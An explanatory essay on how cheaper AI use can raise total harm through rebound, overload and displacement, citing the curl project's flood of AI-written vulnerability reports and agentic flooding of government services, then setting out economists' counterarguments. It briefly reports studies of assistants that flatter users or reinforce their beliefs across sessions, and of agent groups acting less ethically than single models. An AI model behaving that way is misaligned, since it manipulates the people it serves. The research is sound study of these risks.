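# Rebound Effects and Induced Demand as Sources of Harm from Capable AI

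## How cheaper use changes total use

A rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that people lose by using more of something once it becomes cheaper to use. Economists developed the idea for energy, where a household with a more efficient boiler may keep its rooms warmer. A related effect in transport is induced demand, the extra traffic that appears because a road was widened. Both are second-order effects, which come from how people and organisations respond to a technology rather than from its direct action. AI systems make text, code and analysis much cheaper to produce, so people may use more of these too, which matters for safety. Interaction-level safety means that each use of an AI system is acceptable when judged alone. A system with this property could still cause aggregate harm, which appears only in the total of many uses.

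Something similar happened in 2026 to curl, an open-source tool and code library for transferring data over networks. Curl has many billions of installations and a small group of maintainers. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (a CVE is a flaw's entry in a public register of vulnerabilities), lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2025) described how the project handled reports of security flaws in September 2025. Three or four reports came in each week. A team of seven usually answered within the hour, then took between a few hours and several days to decide whether the flaw was real. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

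At first AI made the vulnerability reports worse. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October, Stenberg (2026) analyzed one that cited a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. The reports then improved, and according to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, invented ones have practically vanished since the spring. Within a few months the project received hundreds of reports, all made with some use of AI, and they are typically accurate, though much too long.

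The workload still grew. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, counted about ten new reports a day over one weekend and the days that followed, some twenty times the daily rate a year earlier, though this was a burst and not an average. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that all key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". They had reached overload, which occurs when an institution receives more than its people can examine properly. From 26 October the project told researchers to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where more people could share the work. Attackers can read those posts too, and Stenberg conceded that they would have slightly longer to exploit curl's users.

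Stenberg's slides describe the reports as polished and the bugs in them as real, but say the models are often wrong about whether an attacker could use those bugs, as human reporters also are. Fixing bugs also benefits everyone who runs curl. On 24 October the team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities, and it is far from clear that users would be better off if nobody had found them. The case does show that the quality of each report and the total work of handling them can rise together. Better reports even take longer to handle, Stenberg notes, presumably because an invented crash is quick to dismiss.

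AI may also be increasing demand for government services. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 surges in demand, from 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI use. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, who had a language model write the text and did the rest by hand. The dataset cannot prove that AI caused the surges, and in some cases demand began rising before ChatGPT came out. The strain so far is moderate. Schmitz and colleagues stress that extra demand is not harmful in itself. It becomes a problem when a service is already running close to capacity, as many are.

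### Price, induced demand and externalities

The price elasticity of demand measures how much use grows when the price falls. It is the percentage change in the quantity used for a 1% change in price, written as a positive number. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut raises use by about 5%.

"Price" here includes effort as well as money. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one, but reporting a flaw in curl used to require skilled labour. Part of that labour was building a demonstration that triggers the flaw, which Stenberg says now takes a prompt or two. Dealing with government also takes effort, because people have to work through forms and rules. When Boston introduced an app that made it easier to request municipal services, reports rose by 33%, according to a study that Schmitz and colleagues cite.

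Induced demand is use that would not have happened without the added capacity or the lower cost. Use that has moved from elsewhere does not count. A driver who switches from a side street to a new motorway adds one car to the motorway but none to total traffic. The reports to curl need similar care, because several people now run the same tools and report the same flaw, and human researchers would eventually have found some of the others. The increase may also be temporary. The flaws were already in the code, so cheaper searching may be clearing a backlog, in which case the number of reports should eventually fall. Stenberg expects the reports to slow down at some point, though he expects the load to increase first. A count taken during the surge cannot show whether the rate will fall again or stay higher.

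An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the user and is not in the price. In an example from the firm Contrast Security, quoted in Stenberg's slides, an AI scan of a business application of 1.8 million lines cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming each finding takes an engineer half an hour to review, the review would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much, before any fixes. A company that scans its own code pays both bills, so there is no externality. But if a stranger runs the scan and sends in the results, the stranger pays the $315 and the recipient pays the rest. People who pay so little of the total cost have little reason to stop. Externalities can also be beneficial. Everyone who runs curl gains when somebody else's search leads to a repair.

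### The rebound formula

In *The Rebound Effect*, a working paper for the UK Energy Research Centre, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) classify rebound by where the extra consumption occurs. Direct rebound is greater use of the service that became cheaper, as when the owner of a more efficient car drives further. Indirect rebound comes from spending the savings on other things, as when a household uses what it saves on heating to pay for an overseas holiday. Economy-wide rebound comes from price changes across the economy. For example, if cheaper energy lowers the cost of making steel, goods that contain a lot of steel become cheaper and take customers from goods that contain less.

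Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply the same division to AI. They warn that economy-wide effects are hard to estimate and can be especially large for technologies used in every sector, such as the steam engine or electricity. Their example of direct rebound is that Nvidia, the chip maker, shipped over a million more AI processors in 2024 than in 2023 while the hardware was becoming more efficient. Only the growth caused by the efficiency gains counts as rebound, and the shipment figures don't separate it from growth with other causes.

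The size of a rebound follows from a short formula, which Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway (2025), in *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I*, use as their definition:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving is what an engineer would calculate assuming nobody changes their behaviour. If an improvement is expected to save 10 units of fuel but saves 9, the rebound is 10%. If it saves nothing, the rebound is 100%. Above 100%, total consumption rises. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that using coal more efficiently increases its consumption.

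The link to elasticity is easiest to see for a service whose only cost is energy. Suppose its efficiency doubles.

1. Each unit of the service now needs half the energy, so its price halves.
2. If the elasticity has a constant value e, halving the price multiplies the amount of service people use by 2^e.
3. Total energy is the amount of service times the energy per unit, so it changes by a factor of 2^e × ½, which is 2^(e−1).

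At e = 0.3, energy use falls by about 38% instead of the 50% the engineer expected, so the rebound is 23%. At e = 1, energy use does not change because the extra use cancels the whole saving. At e = 1.4, energy use rises by about 32%. The table also shows the results for a tenfold improvement in efficiency, calculated with 10 in place of 2.

| Elasticity e | Energy use after doubling (before = 1) | Rebound | Energy use after tenfold gain (before = 1) | Rebound |
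|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 23% | 0.20 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 164% | 2.51 | 268% |

Dimitropoulos and Sorrell show that the rebound equals the elasticity for small improvements in efficiency. For large improvements, the rebound is smaller than the elasticity if the elasticity is below 1, and larger if it is above 1. A bigger gain in efficiency therefore saves more energy and loses a smaller share of the potential saving when the elasticity is below 1, but increases consumption more when it is above 1. The faster a technology improves, the more it matters which side of 1 the elasticity is on, and researchers have to measure it separately for roads, energy and AI computing.

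Heun and colleagues caution that a constant elasticity is only an approximation when efficiency changes a lot. One reason is that people eventually have as much of a service as they want. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound from better heating to shrink rapidly once a home is warmer than about 22°C, and to be larger for poor households, who are further from having all the warmth they want.

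They also point out that energy is rarely the only cost, since a car trip also takes a car and the driver's time, and that this can turn a rise in energy use into a fall. If energy makes up a quarter of the service's cost in the e = 1.4 case, and the elasticity applies to the whole cost, doubling the efficiency lowers that cost by only 12.5%. Use of the service then rises by about 21% and energy consumption falls by 40%, whereas it rose by 32% when energy was the only cost. The same arithmetic should hold for AI. As long as a person has to read, check and send whatever the system writes, that person's time is most of the cost, and a lower token price changes little. If AI agents take over those tasks too, the person's time no longer limits the growth in use.

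### An accounting of total harm

The formula deals with one quantity, such as litres of fuel. Harm from AI is more mixed, and a simple sum helps to keep its parts separate. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody should read it as an estimate:

total harm = (harm per use × number of uses) + harm from volume itself + loss of whatever the new use displaces

Total harm can rise even as each use becomes safer, if use grows by a larger factor than the rate of harm falls. If people use a system a million times a year and one use in 10,000 does some fixed amount of damage, 100 uses a year are harmful. If the developer then cuts that rate tenfold, to one in 100,000, while use grows twentyfold, to 20 million, 200 uses a year are harmful and the total damage doubles.

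The safety work still helped, because without it 20 million uses would have done harm 2,000 times. The formula gives a rebound of 211% (an expected fall of 90%, an actual rise of 100%), but that figure is meaningful only if the improvement itself caused the growth in use. It might have caused at least some of it, because people who trust a system more may give it riskier jobs and check its work less. Researchers call this risk compensation, which is riskier behaviour that follows a safety improvement and offsets part of it. If use grew because tokens became cheap, harm still doubled, but the remedy is different. This calculation also leaves out benefits. Twenty times the use may bring roughly twenty times the good, which could make a doubling of harm well worth accepting.

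A high volume of use can cause harm even when no individual use is faulty. If an office can examine 20 submissions a week and 15 arrive, nobody waits long. If 25 arrive each week, the backlog grows by five a week and reaches 260 after a year, even though no submission is worse than before. This kind of harm stays near zero until the office reaches its capacity and then rises quickly, so experience below capacity is a poor guide to what happens above it. Longer submissions also add to the load. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish surges in the number of requests from surges in their complexity, and mention letters to German social courts that ran to more than 4,000 pages.

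The loss of what AI displaces is the hardest effect to quantify. It includes deskilling, in which people lose an ability or never acquire it because a machine does the work, and the loss of institutions that depended on the older way of doing things. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the effects of building AI into sectors such as farming, and describes the size of such effects as uncertain. These losses can take years to show, and no single use of a system causes them.

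Interaction-level tests measure only harm per use, while total harm also depends on the number of uses and the capacity of the office that receives the output. A tester gives the model a prompt or a task and grades the result. More tests make the estimate of harm per use more precise, but only for the kinds of use the tester thought to try. The number of uses has to come from the developer's records, and the receiving office has to provide its own capacity. A typical report to the curl project would do well on such a test because it describes a real bug and includes a working demonstration, and it would get the same grade whether it was the only report that week or one of ten that day.

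## The case that safe interactions can add up to harm

Several researchers argue that AI could do serious harm without a faulty system or a malicious user, the two causes that people thinking about AI risk usually look for.

### Structural and accumulative risk

Analysts commonly divide AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk. A technology creates structural risk when it changes circumstances and incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people face pressure to make harmful choices.

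Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to turn a crisis into a war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Their main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made submarines and missile launchers easier to find, a state might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

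One way to recognise a structural risk is that it would be about the same if one person had acted differently. A more careful engineer can prevent an accident, but if one researcher had held back a report to curl, the maintainers would have been just as overloaded. *TASRA*, Critch and Russell's (2023) taxonomy of risks to whole societies, includes a similar category for harm from automated processes when nobody in particular is primarily responsible. Some safety specialists would not count such harms as safety problems at all, an objection that Fearnley and Habli develop in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*.

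*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how gradual harm could lead to an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Under its accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh describes the process in four steps: a small failure occurs, it spreads through connected systems, feedback makes it larger, and past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. Writers on existential risk usually picture a sudden event instead, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis.

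The hypothesis depends on the empirical premise that the damage from each disruption lasts long enough to add to the next. It would be wrong if markets, courts and elections recovered fully between shocks and later shocks did no more damage than earlier ones. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the thresholds, and without them it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one that is coping. Her illustration, set in 2040, also relies heavily on AI-made propaganda, attacks on power grids and engineered pathogens. Those are cases of misuse, so the scenario shows how harms might combine but provides little evidence about safe interactions.

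Anyone arguing that safe interactions can add up to harm has to explain how individually acceptable uses cause damage together. Researchers have proposed at least three mechanisms, based on consumption, overload and displacement. These rest on different premises, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

### Consumption

Luccioni and colleagues are concerned with AI's environmental footprint. An answer from an AI system can be correct, useful and harmless to the person who asked for it, and still use electricity and water. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

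1. More efficient chips, models and data centres make each use of AI cheaper.
2. When AI is cheaper, people use it more, and companies build it into products that did without it before.
3. The extra use consumes at least as much energy, water and minerals as the efficiency gains saved.
4. The environmental damage is an externality, so users have little reason to hold back.

It follows that efficiency gains will not shrink the footprint unless something else limits use.

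Only the third premise is in dispute, and it is empirical. Luccioni and colleagues call such an outcome "highly plausible". They note that Google reported a 48% rise in greenhouse gas emissions since 2019, which it attributed mainly to energy use in data centres, and that Microsoft reported a 29% rise since 2020. The average data centre became more efficient over the same period. Like the shipments of Nvidia chips, these figures show that growth outpaced efficiency gains, but they don't establish that those gains caused it.

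Developers can also use an efficiency gain to do more computing for each request. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with relatively little computing power, partly because export controls limited its supply of chips. But R1 works through a problem at length before answering, so each answer takes more computing than an answer from earlier models. Consumption can therefore rise even without more users or questions.

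Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency alone has largely been enough to contain the environmental impact of computing in the past. In the early 2000s, forecasters expected the internet boom to cause a surge in energy use. It did not happen, partly because data centres became more efficient than the forecasters had expected. Luccioni and colleagues also accept the energy economist Steve Sorrell's criticism that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies how efficiency, growth and behaviour affect each other. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that efficiency gains do not guarantee a smaller footprint, but it does not establish the stronger claim of backfire.

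These claims would be less plausible if, over several years, AI became cheaper, governments imposed no limits, and AI's total energy use still levelled off or fell. Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that emissions from training models would level off or fall in this way. Backfire is easier to refute, because it requires the extra use caused by lower prices to exceed the whole saving.

The footprint also depends on what AI replaces. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate that an AI system emits between 130 and 1,500 times less carbon per page of text than a human writer. At the lower figure, people would have to produce more than 130 times as many pages before total emissions from writing rose, but this assumes that writers stop emitting carbon when AI takes over their pages, which they do not. If a writer lives much as before, the AI system's emissions add to the writer's own,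 and if the writer spends the free time travelling, total emissions could rise considerably.

### Overload

The second mechanism works through institutions that have to deal with whatever people send them. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, assume for the sake of argument that AI systems do what their users intend and have good values. They argue that AI could still damage a society's ability to work out its own interests and act on them through accountable institutions. For public agencies the argument has four premises:

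1. Staff can read and judge only a limited number of submissions, and an agency often has a legal duty to accept all of them.
2. The time and effort it takes to write a comment, an appeal or a request for records has so far kept the number within that limit.
3. AI makes writing almost free, while careful examination remains expensive.
4. Each person gets more attention by submitting more, so people submit more.

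The agency then falls behind or puts up barriers, such as more complicated forms or fees for faster service. People with money and experience get past these barriers most easily, so they mainly harm everyone else.

The fourth premise describes what game theorists call a congestion game, in which people share a limited resource and each person's use slows down the rest. Suppose 1,000 people each write one letter to an office that can answer 100 letters, which it picks at random. Each person has a 10% chance of an answer. If one of them uses AI to write ten different letters, that person's chance rises to about 65%. If everybody does it, each person's chance falls to just under 10%, because some people now get more than one answer, and the office has 9,000 more letters to sort. Anyone who then goes back to writing one letter has only about a 1% chance of an answer.

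Overload of this kind can happen without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. This supports the first two premises, since a coordinated group exceeded the limit by hand. With AI, people may exceed it without coordinating.

Better-behaved models would not obviously help. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a longer draft by an overlapping group, says the problem "persists regardless of alignment quality", because submissions can overwhelm an office without being deceptive or biased. A developer could stop one customer from generating thousands of letters. But in most of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues documented, ordinary people were acting in good faith, and a model that refused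 to help them would deny them something useful that they were entitled to.

Checking identities would not solve everything either. The same draft describes a hypothetical public consultation that admits only verified citizens, all of whom have AI write their comments. Officials have long treated a well-argued letter as a rough sign that the sender knows and cares about the issue. If every comment is well argued, officials lose that sign and may misread public opinion, even though every comment comes from a real person.

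The third premise is empirical and the most open to challenge, because agencies can also use AI to read submissions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that automated sorting has its own problems, because a strict filter shuts out legitimate citizens, a lenient one lets too many submissions through, and a biased one favors some citizens over others. Human clerks have the same problems, especially when overworked, so the useful comparison is between an AI filter and an overloaded office. The argument would fail if offices received several times as many submissions but kept their waiting times and the accuracy of their decisions steady, without new barriers or many more staff.

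The second premise also needs evidence. The effort required may have kept the numbers down by discouraging frivolous requests or people with good claims and little time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that the old system favoured organised and well-resourced groups. Where effort mostly kept out good claims, some of the extra load is a benefit, though the office has to find the capacity to handle it.

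Overload in one place may also let errors go uncorrected elsewhere. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that hospitals, airlines and other safety-critical fields stay safe by reporting, contesting and learning from mistakes rather than eliminating them. If AI weakens those processes, even a modest error rate can make an institution fragile. A benefits office that wrongly rejects one claim in fifty does limited damage while the appeals office works, but much more when appeals take three years.

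### Displacement

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. The mechanism here is the loss of that need, and the chain of premises is longer and more speculative:

1. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies depend on workers and customers. People who can withhold their money or labour have leverage.
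2. AI gradually becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles.
3. Competition pushes institutions to make the substitution, including those that would rather not.
4. Votes, laws and constitutions do not fully protect people who have lost their other leverage.

Institutions then have less and less reason to look after people's interests. This can happen without any AI system disobeying or deceiving anyone, and each substitution may be sensible. A tax office that replaces a clerk with a reliable system serves the public well in the short term. But the clerk could have refused an unlawful order or told a newspaper about it, and a government that has replaced most of its clerks has fewer people who might do either.

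Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish this scenario from their own because they take it to involve the complete automation of human labour. Their longer draft includes a version in which AI weakens citizens' leverage in work, public debate and politics at the same time. It seems more reasonable to treat leverage as a matter of degree, since a strike is less effective if software can do even half the strikers' work.

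The second premise is a forecast, so we will learn in the coming years whether it is true. The first and fourth can be studied now. Retired people supply little labour, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, which suggests that votes alone can protect a group. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners also spend money, and that today's workers expect to become pensioners. States that live on oil revenue are another partial test, because they need their citizens' taxes less. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether oil makes governments less democratic. The argument would lose its basis if evidence from many countries over decades showed that governments and companies treat people just as well after they stop needing them.

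Displacement has the weakest evidence of the three mechanisms. But waiting for evidence could do the most harm there, because people who have lost their leverage may be unable to get it back.

### Why aligned parts can make a harmful whole

Many researchers hope to make AI safe through alignment, which means getting a system to act according to human intentions or values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a group of aligned systems may not itself be aligned, and that even an aligned group may do harm once it interacts with people and institutions. In the simple case of the letters to the overloaded office, every assistant does exactly what its user wants, but the users end up slightly worse off than if none of them had asked.

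Safety engineers have long held a similar view of other technologies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past disasters to argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives around a machine. Much AI safety work focuses instead on making the model itself more reliable.

Großmann draws on several experiments and models, including a 2018 analysis of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Software sends more officers to a district where police have recorded a lot of crime. The officers record more crime because they are there to see it, the software learns from the new records, and it sends still more officers. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep escalating even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever police are present. Each record is correct, but the software treats the extra records as evidence of more crime in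 the district, when they result from its own decision to send more officers there.

Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test, using models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic sets for its Claude models. They compared single models with organisations of several models. The organisations achieved their business goals more effectively, but their solutions did worse on ethical criteria. In another 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it kept to its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could drive a whole population of agents to the opposite opinion.

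As Großmann notes, none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the group may have exposed faults that were already in the models. This matters less for the general claim, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that alignment does not always carry over from individuals to groups, and congestion games supply one. How often and how badly it fails to carry over is an empirical question. If researchers varied the number of agents, their roles and their means of communication, and found that groups of well-behaved models consistently behaved as well as their members, the claim would be true in principle but have little practical importance.

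Großmann rejects the objection that a truly aligned assistant would foresee the flood of letters and suggest something better, because this would require an accurate forecast of how a complex society will respond, which nobody has. Also, if any harmful outcome proves that a system was misaligned, then aligned systems are harmless only by definition. Großmann therefore wants researchers to define the target of alignment in advance, for example as the user's intentions, and then see what follows.

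Researchers could also test whole groups of agents for alignment. Großmann thinks this only moves the problem up a level, since the group will meet institutions left out of the test. That seems too pessimistic. A group test would not guarantee alignment, but it could catch failures like the one Shen and colleagues found, and a developer could fix those before release.

### Harm over repeated use

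Individually safe uses can also add up to harm for one person. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read the replies one at a time might approve all of them. But over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps offering them, and the user finds it harder to consider any others.

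Li and colleagues' thesis, which they call "trajectory neglect", is that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. A dangerous answer is easy to copy and inspect, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record. Causes are also harder to establish. If a person becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, or the isolation may have led the person to the assistant.

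Part of the thesis is logical: finding no unacceptable reply in a sample does not show that months of use are safe, just as testing one cigarette would reveal little about smoking. The rest is empirical, namely that harms from prolonged use exist and that current assessments miss them. Long studies could refute the empirical part by finding that scores on ordinary output tests predict how users fare after months of use, or that sustained use leaves people no worse off on outcomes the researchers chose beforehand.

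Li and colleagues caution that repeated use is not itself evidence of harm. People go back to an assistant because it helps them, and good advice is supposed to change what they believe and do. A study must therefore name a specific bad outcome and show that the AI contributed to it. The results they cite so far are mixed. People who used AI companions over a week reported feeling less lonely just after using them. In a three-week study, assistants that flattered their users affected how people sought advice and made them less satisfied with real-world social interactions.

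A four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues shows how easy it is to misread such findings. The researchers assigned people to different types of conversation and different ways of talking to a chatbot, and found no significant effect of either on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so those who were already struggling may have used it more.

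## The case that growth in use is mostly a gain

Many economists regard rebound as good news. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it because the extra use is worth more to them than it costs. Counting only the total number of kilometres, letters or tokens leaves out that benefit.

### What extra use is worth

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, base this argument on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they value. Someone who buys a more efficient car could drive as much as before and keep the whole saving. If they drive further instead, the extra trips must be worth at least what they cost to them. Economists use the term consumer surplus for the value a user gets beyond what they pay.

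An invented example shows how to calculate it. Suppose the residents of a town use an AI service to write formal letters. At $10 a letter nobody uses it, and for every dollar the price falls they want ten more letters a month. The price then drops from $6 to $2, which still covers the provider's costs, and use grows from 40 letters to 80. The residents gain in two ways:

- They save $4 on each of the 40 letters they would have bought anyway, which comes to $160.
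- The 40 extra letters are worth between $2 and $6 each to the people who send them, or $4 on average. They cost $2 each, so the surplus is $80.

The total gain is $240 a month. Now suppose each letter also imposes a cost on someone else, such as the office that has to read it.

| External cost per letter | Net value of the 40 extra letters | Net value of the whole price cut |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $80 | $240 |
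| $1 | $40 | $200 |
| $2 | $0 | $160 |
| $4 | −$80 | $80 |
| $6 | −$160 | $0 |
| $8 | −$240 | −$80 |

The extra letters become a net loss when the external cost rises above $2. The price cut as a whole becomes a net loss only above $6, because residents also save money on the letters they were already sending. Between $2 and $6, the town is better off than before the price fell, but it would be better off still if people sent fewer letters.

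If each letter has an external cost of $1, it is worth sending only if the sender values it at $3 or more. Residents who had to pay that full cost would send 70 letters instead of 80, so ten letters do more harm than good. There were also ten too many at the old price, because residents who had to pay the full $7 would have sent 30 instead of 40. The excess comes from the dollar that senders don't pay, not from the drop in price.

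Economists therefore blame the unpriced cost, not the rebound. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that rebound is a benefit of efficiency policy unless its external costs are severe. They think officials who design policies to "mitigate" it have confused using less energy with making people better off. The Breakthrough Institute, in *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound*, agrees that trying to mitigate rebound is ill advised, although its researchers have argued that rebound can be very large.

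This seems right about where the fault lies, but rebound can still do harm while the cost remains unpriced. If each letter costs the office $4 and nobody can make the senders pay, the town would gain from limiting the number of letters. The advice against mitigating rebound is most convincing where the external cost is small or somebody is already dealing with it.

Growth in use is also easier to defend for energy than for letters. A more efficient car burns less fuel per kilometre, so each kilometre costs less and does less damage. As long as the rebound stays below 100%, drivers gain and total pollution still falls. But a letter that is easier to write still takes the office just as long to read, so every extra letter adds to its work.

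Some of the people who use more previously went without, such as poor households with cold homes. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, in *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect*, call LED lighting a step in the right direction for both global warming and global poverty. AI could similarly help people who are entitled to a public service but struggle with its forms.

### Rebound as an argument against efficiency

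In *The rebound effect is overplayed*, a comment in *Nature*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2013) respond to critics who used rebound to argue against energy-efficiency programmes. They accept that rebound is real and that planners should allow for it. But they estimate that changes in behaviour cancel 5 to 30% of the expected energy saving, and that the total loss is no more than 60% once wider economic effects are included, so a programme still saves energy. Wagner, a co-author, attributes the past century's rise in energy use alongside efficiency to economic growth rather than backfire in a blog post titled *Nature comment*. He also sees rebound as a reason for stricter efficiency standards, because a government with a fixed target has to make up for the lost savings, but he could not persuade his co-authors to include this in the article.

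Part of the case is theoretical. If efficient cars reduce the demand for oil, the world price falls and other people buy more. But if they took up the entire saving, the price would return to its old level and they would have no reason to buy more. As Gillingham and colleagues point out, this price effect must therefore always offset less than 100% of the saving. Backfire would need some other cause, such as economic growth set off by the efficiency gain itself. They think that effect is probably small but admit there is little evidence, because a proper test would have to compare a world with the improvement to one without it.

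The reasoning applies to AI more readily than the percentages do. Most of the reliable evidence concerns driving and household electricity, and Gillingham and colleagues warn against assuming that an elasticity measured in one place and period holds in another. A driver has limited time to spend in a car, whereas a company can run as many AI agents as it is willing to pay for. Even so, losing part of a benefit is a poor reason to give up the rest, and this is also true of a safety improvement that risk compensation only partly offsets.

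### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are optimistic for a different reason. They compare AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies, and expect people and institutions to determine its effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain in which researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use those products, and organisations and laws change to accommodate them. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of a capability, an AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps as early adoption.

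Each stage takes time, and a better model may not speed up the later ones. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so users, employers and governments have many opportunities to shape the result, even if capabilities improve quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access to a capability from actual use. Almost a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures are old by the standards of AI, and they show that use lags behind access but not how long the lag will last. The AI-generated reports sent to curl, by contrast, multiplied within months.

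Narayanan and Kapoor think a "normal" technology can still cause harm. They expect large social effects that nobody can predict from the technology alone, and they recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes its main example from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted the same tools, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and software became more secure. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early years of internet attacks were painful.

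Their proposals include paying more outside experts to find and report flaws. Curl's experience suggests that more reports make a system more resilient only if somebody has time to act on them.

The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but thinks the risks may justify extraordinary government action. They concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI, and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

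The first concession also matters for overload, even when nobody is attacking anything. A citizen can start writing letters with AI in an afternoon. The office that receives them may need a new budget, new software and perhaps a change in the law before it can use AI to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. Slow adoption protects society when the organisation that could do harm with AI adopts it slowly, but it makes overload worse when senders adopt AI quickly and the receiving institution does not.

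Großmann agrees that people and institutions mediate AI's effects, but replies that institutions also adapt to the new incentives and can create new risks in doing so. An employer that receives too many applications might, for instance, consider only people its staff already know, which would solve its own problem but shut out everyone without connections.

### How much "safety" should cover

Another objection is that many of these harms, real or not, have little to do with safety. Safety engineers traditionally use the word to mean freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, it now also covers different kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as a decline in emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli call this change concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way ideas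 about harm widen over time.

Critics object that AI safety has come to cover too much. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the result to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers in their jobs. A field responsible for everything would have no clear methods or priorities. Developers might also find it easier to present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

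Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change is good or bad overall. They warn that calling everything a safety issue would make the word "safety" useless, but also that the traditional definition may miss serious harms. A wider definition can at least force developers to state which harms they have considered.

The objection is reasonable as a point about the division of labour, since an expert in public administration probably knows more than an AI developer about clearing a backlog of appeals. But assigning the problem to another field doesn't help the people waiting for their appeals, and somebody still has to notice that cheap AI is adding to the queue. The objection also applies to some of the alleged aggregate harms more than others. Even the traditional definition covers environmental damage from data centres, though it doesn't cover citizens' loss of leverage over their governments.

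### Where the argument is weakest

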